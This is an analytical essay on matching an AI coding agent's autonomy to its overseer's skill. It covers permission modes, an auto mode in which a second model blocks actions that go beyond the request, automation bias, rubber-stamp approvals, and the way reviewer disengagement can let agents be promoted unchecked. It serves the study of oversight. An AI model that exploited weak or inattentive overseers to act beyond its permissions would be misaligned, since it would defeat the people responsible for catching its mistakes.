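# Matching an AI agent's autonomy to the skill of the person overseeing it

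## Autonomy levels, overseers and the dispute over who sets the limit

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as running commands, editing files, filling in web forms or sending messages. Its autonomy level is how much it may do before a person must be involved. Its overseer is the person responsible for noticing and stopping its mistakes, often the user. The autonomy level can depend on how good the agent is or on how much damage an action could do. Some overseers are much better than others at telling a sound action from a harmful one, and people disagree over whether the autonomy level should also depend on that skill.

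Suppose two people at an online shop give the same agent the same job. The shop's database keeps each customer's phone number in a single column, and the agent has to split it into a country code and a local number. It writes a migration, which is a script that changes the structure of a database and moves the data to fit. The script makes two new columns, copies the numbers across and deletes the old column. Before running it, the agent stops and asks each person for permission, with the same message and the same two buttons. One is a new programmer a few weeks into the job, and the other has looked after databases for fifteen years. The specialist sees that numbers typed without a country code will not copy properly, that the script deletes the originals straight afterwards, and that nobody has made a backup, while the new programmer sees a command much like the ones in the tutorials, from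 an agent that has been right all morning.

A permission prompt is an agent's request for approval before it takes an action. The auto-approve setting lets actions run without these prompts. Programmers also call it "yolo mode", and GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) uses that nickname when announcing a switch that lets company administrators turn auto-approve off.

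Some products now offer a middle option, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a Manual mode that stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In its auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a separate model reviews actions and blocks any that go beyond the request, and new interactive sessions now start in this mode unless someone has chosen otherwise. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists three settings for VS Code, the company's program for writing code: Manual, Assisted (a language model judges each action and refers the ones it does not approve to the user) and Allow all. A user's approval can also cover later actions. In VS Code a user can approve a command once, for the session or permanently, so someone who picks "always" for the command that runs migrations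 may also be approving future migrations. Approving the first words of a command covers whatever follows them.

These settings are a poor guide to how capable the agent is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a decision separate from capability. An agent that does very well on tests has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while a mediocre one can run unattended on a narrow, simple job. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from the range of tools an agent has. An agent with only a calculator may run all day unsupervised, and one with many tools may often stop to ask. Claude Code separates autonomy from capability by having the program around the model enforce the permission rules. Anthropic points out that instructions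 to the model change what it tries to do but not what the program allows. The same model could therefore run migrations without approval when the specialist oversees it and stop before each one when the new programmer does.

### The user's role at each level

Users do not always know their role when working with an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no agreed definition of "agent" and argue that differences between definitions shape what people expect. OpenAI emphasizes doing tasks independently for someone, while Anthropic emphasizes a model that directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their role while working with an agent, and some misunderstood when they had to take over.

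Feng and colleagues rank agents on a five-level scale according to what is left for the user to do.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request while the user plans and runs the work | Full control: the agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves a suggestion |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan, and can take over the agent's part at any time |
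| 3. Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences | Pauses the agent, comments, requests changes; may have no way to take over |
| 4. Approver | Turns to the user only when stuck, when it needs a password or the like, or before a consequential action | Says yes or no, and can name beforehand the actions that need approval |
| 5. Observer | Plans and does everything alone | Reads activity logs and has an emergency off-switch |

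An operator has to know the job. At level 1 the shop's new programmer would plan the migration, and the agent would explain a term or complete a line of code. Feng and colleagues think this level suits high-stakes expert work and people who are still learning. A collaborator has to judge a plan, know which parts to keep from the agent (the deletion, for instance) and be able to finish the agent's share by hand if the agent goes wrong. A consultant mainly has to answer questions well, such as whether any other program still reads the old column and whether the shop has customers abroad. Consultants may be unable to edit the work themselves, so they must also be able to explain a correction in words.

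The approver judges a finished proposal from what the prompt shows. In the shop's case, the approver must read a script and work out which rows it will fail on, as carefully at the fortieth prompt as at the first. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of this level, and add that an agent may have trouble recognising which actions are consequential enough to ask about. An observer must spot trouble in a log early enough to switch the agent off before it does damage. That might not be possible in the migration, since stopping the agent after the script has deleted the old column would not restore the data.

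The higher levels take less of the overseer's time, but not obviously less skill. The approver may even need more skill than the collaborator in one respect, because the approver did not help make the plan. Permission prompts fit the scale a little awkwardly, since an agent that asks before every command has low autonomy by Feng and colleagues' definition, yet the person answering is doing an approver's work. However, Feng and colleagues also mention that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, the user's interventions may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone.

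Engineers were ranking ways to divide work between people and machines long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which gave the field a ten-level scale. In the wording that later became standard, the computer offers no help at level 1, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, which is in effect a permission prompt. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion.

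A single ladder poorly describes a machine that does a lot of one kind of work and very little of another. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore assigned separate levels to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This fits the shop's agent better, because it inspects the database and drafts the script unasked, and waits only before running it. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. Overseeing an agent, for example, means checking a migration the agent wrote for faults, which is a different job from writing one.

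### Trusting too much and too little

A permission prompt is useful only if the answer to it depends on the action. Researchers studying older kinds of automation have named the ways this goes wrong. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect or under-use of it "disuse", which they traced largely to false alarms. They used "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effects on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the machine. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) took the research to show that operators often both over-rely and under-rely on automated aids.

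Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), connect these errors to trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Over-trust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Their examples of over-trust include the pilots of an Airbus A320 who failed to take manual control as the autopilot flew the aircraft into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its automated navigation failed and it drifted off course for 24 hours. As an example of distrust, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. People short of time may rely on a system they do not much trust, so an overseer might approve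 an agent's action only because a deadline is close.

Lee and See measure trust against the system's capabilities alone. When a person oversees an agent, trust can also be measured against that person's ability to check the agent's work. Suppose an agent writes a sound migration nineteen times in twenty. If a new programmer reads all twenty scripts line by line, understands half of each and still feels that they have been checked, the programmer is relying on a check that did not really take place. Over-trusting an agent therefore means relying on it more than its reliability, or the overseer's ability to check it, warrants. Whether trust grows with use faster than that ability does is an empirical question.

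Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on what an automated system reports or recommends. It can lead to an error of omission, in which the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an overseer may never look at a step if the agent raised no prompt about it. It can also lead to an error of commission, in which the person follows a wrong recommendation, such as approving a faulty script because the agent proposed it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists false legal accusations and deaths among the harms that have already resulted from automation bias.

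Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias occurs in novices and experts alike, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. This weakens the case for relying on expert overseers, but it does not show that experts and novices catch the same number of errors. A specialist prone to the bias may still stop far more bad migrations than a beginner who could not have recognised one.

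### Reliability, risk and skill

Whether it is safe to let an agent run something depends on at least three quantities, which are easy to confuse in arguments about autonomy. The agent's reliability is how often its actions on this kind of task are sound. The action's risk is how much harm a bad action would do and how hard that harm would be to undo. Oversight skill is the overseer's ability to tell good actions from bad ones on this kind of task and to intervene in time. This skill depends on the task as well as the person, so the database specialist may be a poor judge of an agent's changes to the shop's tax return.

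The expected loss per action is roughly *p* × (1 − *s*) × *C*, where *p* is the chance that a proposed action is bad, *s* is the share of bad actions that the overseer stops, and *C* is the loss from each one that gets through. In an invented example, one migration in fifty is bad, and a bad one takes 100 hours to repair. With nobody checking, the expected loss is 0.02 × 100, or 2 hours per migration. A specialist who stops eight bad migrations in ten reduces it to 0.4 hours, while a new programmer who stops one in ten reduces it to 1.8. If the action were reformatting a file, and a mistake took six minutes to repair, the same rates would put the difference between the two overseers at about five seconds per action.

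The same figures show something less obvious. The prompt saves 1.6 hours per migration when the specialist answers it and 0.2 when the new programmer does, so that the person who seems to need the prompt most gets the least from it. A stricter setting for a weak overseer helps mainly if it blocks the action or sends the question to somebody else. (The formula leaves out the cost of stopping good actions. It also treats the three quantities as independent, which is generous, since people may well check a reliable agent less carefully.)

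Existing controls take account of the action's risk, the agent and, less directly, the user's skill. By default, VS Code runs common read-only commands without asking but requires approval for commands that delete files, a rule based on risk. Anthropic restricts auto mode to its newer models, regardless of who is using them. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, based on its technical specifications and operating environment but not the user's ability. Skill appears mostly in advice. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* recommends the default approvals to people who are still learning what the agent does, and lets users decide whether they fit that description.

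There are three main positions on how to set the limit. The first is that an agent should get more autonomy on a kind of task only after its overseer has shown they can catch its mistakes on that kind of task. The second is that users should choose the level for themselves, whether they are the new programmer or the specialist. The third is that the risk of an action should set the same limit for everyone, so both people at the shop would face the same restriction before the same deletion.

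## The case for matching autonomy to each overseer's proven skill

When a new programmer approves an agent's migration script, the log shows that a person checked it. If the programmer can't tell a bad script from a good one, the check hasn't reduced the risk, and colleagues who see the approval have less reason to check the script themselves. This is the main reason to require people to prove their skill before they may approve an agent's actions or let it act without asking.

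Such a rule would stop the new programmer from approving migrations alone. It would also spare the specialist many prompts, because the shop can reasonably let someone who reliably catches bad migrations choose which ones to inspect. Neither result would carry over to other work. On the shop's tax return, a bookkeeper who has never seen a migration might soon earn more authority than the specialist.

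Autonomy should depend on proven skill because people judge their own competence badly. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, cites work showing that people who overestimate their own skill rely too little on AI advice. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it would lead an overseer to refuse sound actions. The survey also warns that a flawed result can look clean when a human signs it off, so the flaw gets through unless someone audits the human's review.

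Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, sum up the difference between experts and novices working with an AI agent as "experts decide, novices approve". They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use the same agent on the same data-science task for half an hour. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, and the participants were told in the instructions that the data did not record who had left. Given only these instructions, the agent invents a substitute for the missing record from some of the other columns, then uses those same columns to predict it, so the resulting accuracy of 90% or more is meaningless. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 handed in one with this fault. Two experts noticed the circularity in their own model, but no novice did. On a test of how well they understood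 what they had built, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%.

The groups were small (eight experts and twelve novices, grouped by self-rated skill), and the task was to produce an analysis, which is quite different from answering permission prompts. Three of the experts scored zero for understanding. Ma and colleagues found that experts who understood little had been very hands-off; one passed the whole job to three helper agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Expertise seems to have made a proper check possible without guaranteeing it. This is a reason to test what overseers catch, since selecting them by job title would have approved all eight experts.

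### What a review is worth

With the cost of the overseer's time and of wrongly stopped actions added to the earlier formula, the expected cost of an action that needs approval is

*r* + *p* × (1 − *s*) × *C* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *b*

As before, *p* is the chance that an action is harmful, *s* is the share of harmful actions the overseer stops (their hit rate), and *C* is the loss from each one that gets through. Each review costs *r*. The overseer's false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of good actions they stop, and each false alarm costs *b*.

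Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the agent's actions are harmful. Each harmful action takes 1,000 minutes of work (about 17 hours) to repair, each review takes 1 minute, and each wrongly blocked action wastes 5 minutes. With no oversight, the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 minutes per action. A specialist who catches 80% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 5% of good ones reduces the loss to about 3.25 minutes, made up of 1 for the review, 2 for the harms missed and 0.25 for the good actions blocked. A novice who catches 20% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 30% of good ones raises it to about 10.5 minutes, made up of 1 for the review, 8 for the harms missed and 1.5 for the good actions blocked.

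Instead of approving each action, the overseer could watch the agent work, at a cost of 0.2 per action. The total cost per action is 3.2 if the specialist catches and reverses 70% of harms this way, and 9.2 if the novice does so for 10%. The shop could also forbid the agent this kind of action. It would then pay for no reviews and suffer no harms, but it would lose 5 on each of the 99% of actions that would have been sound, an average of 4.95 per action.

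| Arrangement (invented figures) | Cost per action, specialist | Cost per action, novice |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 10 | 10 |
| Overseer approves every action | 3.25 | 10.5 |
| Overseer monitors and reverses harms | 3.2 | 9.2 |
| Agent may not take the action | 4.95 | 4.95 |

The claim that a novice's prompts do more harm than good depends heavily on the figures. They assume that the novice stops good actions more often than bad ones, which could happen because a careful but unfamiliar command may alarm a beginner more than a deletion that looks like the tutorial. If each harm cost 1,250 instead of 1,000, the novice's reviews would roughly break even. The gap between the two people depends much less on the figures. Even a novice who never blocked a good action would only bring the cost down to 9, because most of the bad actions would still go through.

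For the specialist, watching the agent costs about the same as approving its actions and takes a fifth of the attention. This is the argument for giving a skilled overseer a more autonomous agent, but it holds only if the specialist can undo the harm. The specialist should keep approving actions in the shop's migration because the script deletes the original phone numbers.

The novice's column in the table fits the position less well. Having the novice approve each step gives a worse result than having the novice watch an agent run freely, so reducing autonomy by adding approval prompts will make things worse for the person the rule should protect. Keeping the agent away from the action does protect the novice.

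### Protecting an overseer who cannot yet judge

A limit on what the agent can do works equally well whoever is overseeing it. Sharvesh and Levinstein (2025) call the acts available to an agent its "reach". Their decision theory of when to delegate to an AI system weighs reach along with how well the agent's values match the user's and how accurate its beliefs are. The shop can cut the agent's reach by giving it a copy of the database to work on, or an account that cannot delete columns. If the agent has only a copy, the new programmer can use it all day and the worst it can do is ruin that copy.

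Making actions reversible changes the calculation even more. If an automatic backup reduces the cost of a bad migration from 1,000 to 100, the expected cost of an unchecked migration falls to 1. Having the specialist approve each migration would then cost about 1.45, and having the novice do it would cost about 3.3, so neither should be asked to approve them.

When the shop can neither block an action nor make it reversible, it can have the specialist answer the novice's prompts. The loss then returns to 3.25 plus whatever the interruption and the wait add, which beats a ban as long as the extra stays under about 1.7 per action. However, this depends on the specialist's competence. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), a mathematical study of calibrated autonomy, proposes a remedy that hands some decisions to a reviewer, and it preserves the system's helpfulness only by assuming that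 the reviewer is competent. If reviewers rubber-stamp the uncertain cases, helpfulness falls in proportion to how many cases the system hands over.

Low autonomy for a weak overseer should mean a smaller workspace, automatic backups and a colleague's sign-off. The overseer should still see the agent's proposals and practise judging them, because people need to see bad migrations to learn to catch them.

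### What a graduated scheme needs

Graduated licensing gives people privileges in stages as they gain experience or pass tests. Many countries license new drivers this way, and Tesla for a time required car owners to earn access to its driver-assistance software with a driving score. The stages for an overseer of database migrations might look like this.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the overseer does | What it takes to move up |
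|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Run migrations on a copy of the database | Practises judging them, while a specialist decides about the real database | Catching enough planted errors with few false alarms |
| Second signature | Run a real migration after two approvals | Judges first, before seeing the specialist's answer | Judgments on real work that hold up, and a harder test |
| Sole approver | Run a real migration after one approval | Approves, refuses or asks for help | Spotting and reversing harm in time during drills |
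| Monitor | Run reversible migrations without asking | Watches, and rolls back mistakes | |

Each permission has to be narrow enough that skill on one part of it predicts skill on the rest. "Programming" is too broad, since someone who reviews web pages well may know nothing about databases. "Splitting phone-number columns" is so narrow that the shop would need hundreds of permissions. "Migrations that change or delete customer data" is probably about right, though nobody can be confident of that without seeing how people's results vary from task to task.

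Giving an overseer a more autonomous agent should require better evidence than a clean record. If 1% of actions are harmful, a person who approves everything without reading it still has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 actions without approving a harmful one (0.99^100). A planted-error test mixes known bad actions into the work and counts how many the overseer catches, so it would expose someone who approves everything.

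The cost model can also help set the pass mark. With the invented figures, an overseer with a 5% false-alarm rate must stop about 63% of bad actions before requiring their approval costs less than a ban. If each harm costs 10,000, the overseer must stop about 96%, and the specialist, who stops 80%, fails. The pass mark should therefore depend on how much harm an action could do. For some actions it may be higher than anyone can reach, and the scheme should let no one approve those alone.

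Demotion should be automatic. An overseer who begins to miss planted errors is unlikely to volunteer for a lower level, and a busy manager may put off raising the problem, so the software should restore the earlier restrictions as soon as the overseer's results fall below the passing score. The overseer can then retake the test. People will also resist a demotion less if it means a week of second signatures than if it goes in their personnel file.

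Every permission should also expire. An overseer who has approved no migrations for several months may have become worse at judging them, and the agent may have changed. A new version can make fewer of the mistakes the overseer learned to spot and more of a kind they have never seen.

### How doctors and pilots earn their permissions

Medicine and aviation both give people authority in steps, and medical training does it task by task. In 2005 Olle ten Cate introduced the "entrustable professional activity", a unit of work that supervisors can hand over completely once a trainee has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437* (Brunnquell, Al‐Hallaq and colleagues, 2025) explains how to use the idea in training medical physicists, whose work includes checking radiotherapy plans and testing the machines that deliver the radiation.

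A trainee has one of five levels for each activity. At level 1, the trainee may only observe. At level 2, the trainee does the work under full supervision, for instance with the supervisor in the room and ready to step in. At level 3, the supervisor is on call and at first double-checks every finding, then only the key ones, and later reviews the work promptly from a distance. At level 4, the trainee works unsupervised, and at level 5 the trainee may supervise others.

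Brunnquell and colleagues recommend writing a description of each activity. It should state the activity's limits (it might exclude patients who have had radiotherapy before), what could happen to a patient if someone does it badly, and when permission to do it lapses for lack of practice. It should also require more than one source of evidence and a minimum number of assessments. An assessor might watch the trainee check plans, ask what they would do in a rare situation, and review checks the trainee has done alone.

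Several programmes are careful about who judges a trainee. *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States* describes 15 training programmes for children's doctors in which committees assigned the levels for each activity twice a year. On the rating form in *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance*, supervisors first had to state whether they had directly observed the student caring for patients, and they could answer "unable to evaluate". Brunnquell and colleagues want several observers for each trainee, because a supervisor's trust also depends on their own temperament, workload and biases.

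These supervisors look for more than competence. Brunnquell and colleagues list humility among the ingredients of a good entrustment decision, meaning that the trainee recognises their limits and asks for help. Humility would also be valuable in someone who oversees an agent. A new programmer who catches few bad migrations alone, but knows which ones to pass to the specialist, may be safer than a more skilled colleague who never asks. A test with only "approve" and "refuse" buttons would miss this, so it should have a third for asking somebody else.

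Reaching a level must also change what the person may do. In *Entrustable professional activities versus competencies and skills*, ten Cate and Schumacher (2022) complain that some programmes declare a trainee ready for unsupervised work and then supervise them exactly as before, because regulations require it. The decision then has no practical effect, and trainees collect signatures just to get through the course. A certificate for overseers would become the same kind of formality if earning it didn't change the agent's settings.

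In medicine's levels, the right to supervise others comes last, after unsupervised practice, so people learn to do the work before they supervise it. A new programmer who receives an agent on the first day becomes a supervisor at once, and the agent works faster than any trainee. The comparison is imperfect, since a person might learn to check migrations without becoming good at writing them, but it is still a reason for caution about giving agents to beginners.

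EASA's *FCL.700 Circumstances in which class or type ratings are required*, part of the European Union's aviation rules, generally requires licensed pilots to hold a valid rating for the class or type of aircraft they fly. To get a rating, a pilot must take a training course, pass a theory examination (at least 100 multiple-choice questions for an aircraft with more than one pilot) and pass a skill test. Most ratings last one year. A pilot whose rating has lapsed must be assessed, take refresher training if the assessor thinks it necessary, and pass a proficiency check. Some airlines train and assess their pilots continuously, and a pilot who leaves such a programme after failing to show acceptable competence may not use the rating until they pass a new assessment or check.

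American airline pilots must also stay in practice between tests. *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), requires at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aeroplane within the previous 90 days. A pilot who falls short must make three more, observed by a check pilot, in the aeroplane or an approved simulator. At least one of these takeoffs must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and the check pilot may require further manoeuvres before certifying the pilot as proficient. The rule applies to both the pilot and the airline, which may not use anyone who is out of practice.

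The simulated engine failure serves the same purpose as a planted error. Real engines fail so rarely that a pilot could make hundreds of routine takeoffs without showing whether they can handle a failure, just as an overseer could approve hundreds of sound migrations without showing whether they can catch a faulty one. A scheme for overseers would need to check both recent practice and the ability to catch errors, because someone can approve migrations every day without having that ability.

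Medical levels and type ratings solve different parts of the problem. A medical level applies to a person doing a particular activity and depends on the judgment of people who have watched them work. This suits jobs with many right answers but would be hard to use in a small shop where nobody is qualified to judge the new programmer. A type rating applies to a person using a particular machine and depends on standard tests with fixed dates. These tests are fairer between people and easier to automate, but they cover only what the examiners thought to include.

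An overseer's permission would have to name both the task and the agent. In aviation, pilots who move to another variant of the same type need either "familiarisation", which means acquiring some extra knowledge, or "differences training", which also requires practice on the aircraft or a training device. The shop could likewise have overseers read a page of notes after a small update to its agent, and take another planted-error test after a change of model. Handling updates may be the hardest part of aviation's approach to copy, because agents change far more often than aircraft do.

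Schemes already in use also show the benefits and drawbacks of this approach. Brunnquell and colleagues report that 30 Dutch medical programmes had moved to individual, activity-based training by 2019, and that training became three months shorter on average. This is consistent with the claim that testing people lets skilled trainees move on sooner. In Canada, residents and supervisors reported better feedback and better tracking of progress, but also more work. These results do not show that patients came to less harm.

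### Proposals that test only the agent

"Earned autonomy" is a popular phrase in writing about AI agents, and it usually means that the agent earns the autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that their autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". It advises developers to base the decision on data about the agent's performance, and it advises organisations that deploy agents to match human intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. The alignment, accuracy and reach that Sharvesh and Levinstein discuss are also properties of the agent.

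*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) presents the most detailed scheme. Its agent learns one professional's way of working and has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. At first the agent only observes, and then it drafts work in isolation while a supervisor reviews every draft. At the next level it prepares work for real use, but a person must approve the work before it has any outside effect. At the highest level the agent acts alone under continuous monitoring, and the person handles exceptions. These levels look much like the stages of supervision in medical training, with the agent in the trainee's place.

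For most promotions, Weber and Taneja rely on the correction rate, the share of the agent's outputs that the human corrects. They divide the outputs into batches of equal size. The rate in the latest batch must be below a set threshold and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the system has a validated automatic scorer, enough of the outputs must pass that too. A human must also authorise the promotion. The system demotes the agent automatically if corrections rise too far or the work becomes unfamiliar.

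This approach is weak because the correction rate depends on both how often the agent is wrong and how many of its errors the reviewer catches. Suppose that 10% of an agent's outputs are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches eight errors in ten will correct 8% of the outputs, and a bored one who catches two in ten will correct 2%. If promotion requires a correction rate below 5%, the agent will be promoted only under the bored reviewer. Requiring corrections to be falling does not help, because they also fall when a reviewer gradually loses interest. Demotion has the same problem, since corrections cannot rise if the reviewer has stopped making them.

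Weber and Taneja recognise that few corrections may mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who no longer checks carefully. They recommend monitoring the reviewer's engagement with periodic "seeded checks", their term for planted errors. This would bring the overseer's hit rate into the scheme, but only as a safeguard on the agent's promotion, and the overseer would still have no level of their own. Their trial does not establish whether the safeguard works, because it scored the quality of the agent's outputs, with one AI model judging another's work before any human had validated it.

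The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose leave out the overseer completely. A developer would submit an agent to a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The certifying body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. Feng and colleagues say that a change to the agent or its surroundings, such as a new tool that can manipulate a database, could invalidate the certificate. But the certificate would remain valid if the shop's specialist left and the new programmer took over.

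The overseer's skill could affect an agent's certified level without appearing on the certificate. Feng and colleagues suggest finding the level by testing the agent with a user on standby, who may be a person or another AI, and increasing that user's involvement until the agent reaches a set score. An agent might reach the score with a few well-placed refusals from the database specialist, which would put it at level 4, but need far more help from the new programmer or never reach it. A buyer who saw only "level 4" would not know how skilled an approver the agent needs.

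There are good reasons to test the agent first. If only 0.1% of its actions were harmful and the other invented figures stayed the same, running it unchecked would cost 1 per action, while having the specialist approve every action would cost 1.45. When fewer than about one action in 640 is harmful, even the specialist's reviews cost more than they save. Better agents will therefore make many permission prompts pointless, whoever answers them. But if a mistake could cost 100,000, the same reliable agent would cost 100 per action unchecked, about 21 with the specialist approving and about 82 with the novice. A certificate for the agent would be the same whether the specialist or the novice approved its actions, even though this is where the shop has most to lose.

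*Trusting an Agent Beyond Your Expertise* (Eisele, 2026) argues that people deciding how much authority to delegate to an agent should weigh what they know about the particular task against how far the damage from a mistake could spread, whether they could recover from it, and who else relies on the system. Eisele used an agent to repair a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and argues that seeing the repair succeed was not enough to justify trusting the agent. By this rule, someone who knows little about Linux could reasonably let an agent work freely on a hobby computer that holds nothing important, but should not do so on the server that runs a shop.

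The rule is free and needs no examiner, so it is about as much as most individuals could use today. Its weakness is that it relies on users to judge their own knowledge. The new programmer who has read all the tutorials may wrongly believe they understand migrations, and will then delegate too much while following the rule. The questions about damage are easier to answer accurately, because anyone can find out whether a backup exists and how many people use the database. Eisele also urges people to learn alongside the agent so that they can keep questioning its work. The new programmer, for example, could ask why the script deletes the old column before anyone has checked the new ones, and try it on a copy first.

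## The case for letting users set autonomy themselves

Eisele's rule lets users decide how much autonomy to give an agent, and the companies that make coding agents mostly do the same. One argument for this is that users know the circumstances of the task. The new programmer at the shop knows whether the agent is working on the real customer database or on a copy that takes five minutes to replace, whether the migration has to be ready by noon, and whether a colleague will read the script later anyway. An examiner who certified the programmer in March knows none of this. People also differ in how much risk they will accept to save an hour, and when they are risking only their own hobby project, there seems to be little reason for anyone else to decide for them.

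Users can start with a cautious setting and loosen or tighten it as they learn what the agent does well and badly, without anyone having to test their skill first. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, argue that oversight should fit each developer's tolerance for risk, the stakes of the task and the developer's evolving trust in the agent. They do not include the developer's ability to spot a bad action among these factors.

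Of the terms in the earlier cost formula, users generally know the costs to them of a mistake (*C*), a review (*r*) and a wrongly blocked action (*b*), and they get some idea of how often an agent goes wrong (*p*) by working with it. Their own hit rate (*s*) and false-alarm rate (*f*) are harder to learn this way. Someone who approves a bad migration may hear about it weeks later, when a courier can't phone a customer, or never, and someone who refuses a sound one rarely finds out that it was sound. Much of the dispute over this position is about whether people can set autonomy well without knowing those two rates.

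### The settings on offer

Claude Code has six permission modes, and a user can switch between most of them mid-session with a keystroke. Besides the Manual and auto modes, Anthropic describes one that lets the agent, without asking, edit files in the working folder and run a few common file commands there, including the one that deletes files. In plan mode, the agent reads the code and proposes changes but normally makes none until the user approves the plan. Another mode blocks any action that would otherwise need a prompt unless the user has allowed it in advance, which suits automated jobs with nobody there to answer. Bypass mode runs nearly everything without prompts or safety checks.

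Users can add standing rules to the mode that allow, ask about or deny particular actions. The database specialist might allow the command that runs the tests, require a prompt before any migration, and deny anything that touches the backups. Deny rules hold in every mode, including bypass. A user in auto mode can also tell the agent not to do something, but Claude Code may lose that instruction when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule to anyone who wants a guarantee.

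OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two settings that control the autonomy of Codex, its coding agent. The sandbox mode sets what the agent is technically able to do, such as which folders it can write to, and the approval policy sets when it must stop and ask. OpenAI invites users to configure both "based on your risk tolerance". With the usual settings, Codex can edit files and run commands in the current folder but must ask before leaving the folder or using the internet. OpenAI recommends starting in read-only mode for a folder without version control, presumably because the user could not easily get an earlier version back. A newer OpenAI guide also describes automatic review and full access, which appear in the desktop app's menu only after the user enables them in settings.

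In the spring, GitHub (2026) announced that users of Copilot, its coding agent, could choose a permission level for each session in VS Code. Under "Bypass Approvals", according to Microsoft, the agent acts without asking permission but still waits when it has a question only the user can answer. Under "Autopilot", it approves its own actions and works until it has finished. GitHub's *CLI command reference* lists options for approving particular tools and web addresses in advance, or everything at once. Microsoft advises users to limit blanket approval to a single session unless they need it in all their projects.

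Employers can narrow these choices. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives a configuration that limits users to two sandbox modes, read-only and the current workspace. Within such limits, users can pick any setting without showing that they would recognise a bad action.

Many users set the agent's autonomy themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Many of the rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

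Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Someone who favours user choice could argue that this is sensible, since people may be saving their attention for plans, where a correction does the most good. Anthropic suspects that many people approve prompts by reflex, which is partly why it began making auto mode the default in August. The approval rate alone can't show which explanation is right, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the proposed actions if 97% of them were sound.

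### What experienced users do differently

Most of the evidence that people adjust their oversight as they use agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions from two sources. In Claude Code, the company's researchers could follow whole sessions and see how often people turned on full auto-approve and how often they interrupted the agent. For agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, the researchers could see only nearly a million separate actions, which they could not reliably group into sessions. Privacy constraints kept them from reading the conversations, so they had Claude classify the material, including people's reasons for interrupting.

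Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In Feng and colleagues' terms, users move from approver towards observer. Anthropic found a similar pattern among its customers' agents, where people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success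 rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3, though improvements in the agent could explain both changes.

The study cannot show whether the additional interruptions caught real errors. It counts the turns people interrupted but not the bad turns they let pass, so nobody can use it to calculate a hit rate, the share of bad turns that were interrupted. Suppose ten turns in every hundred go wrong, and two users each interrupt nine of the hundred. The first user catches eight bad turns, while the second catches one and interrupts the other eight turns out of impatience. Both have an interruption rate of 9%, but their hit rates are 80% and 10%.
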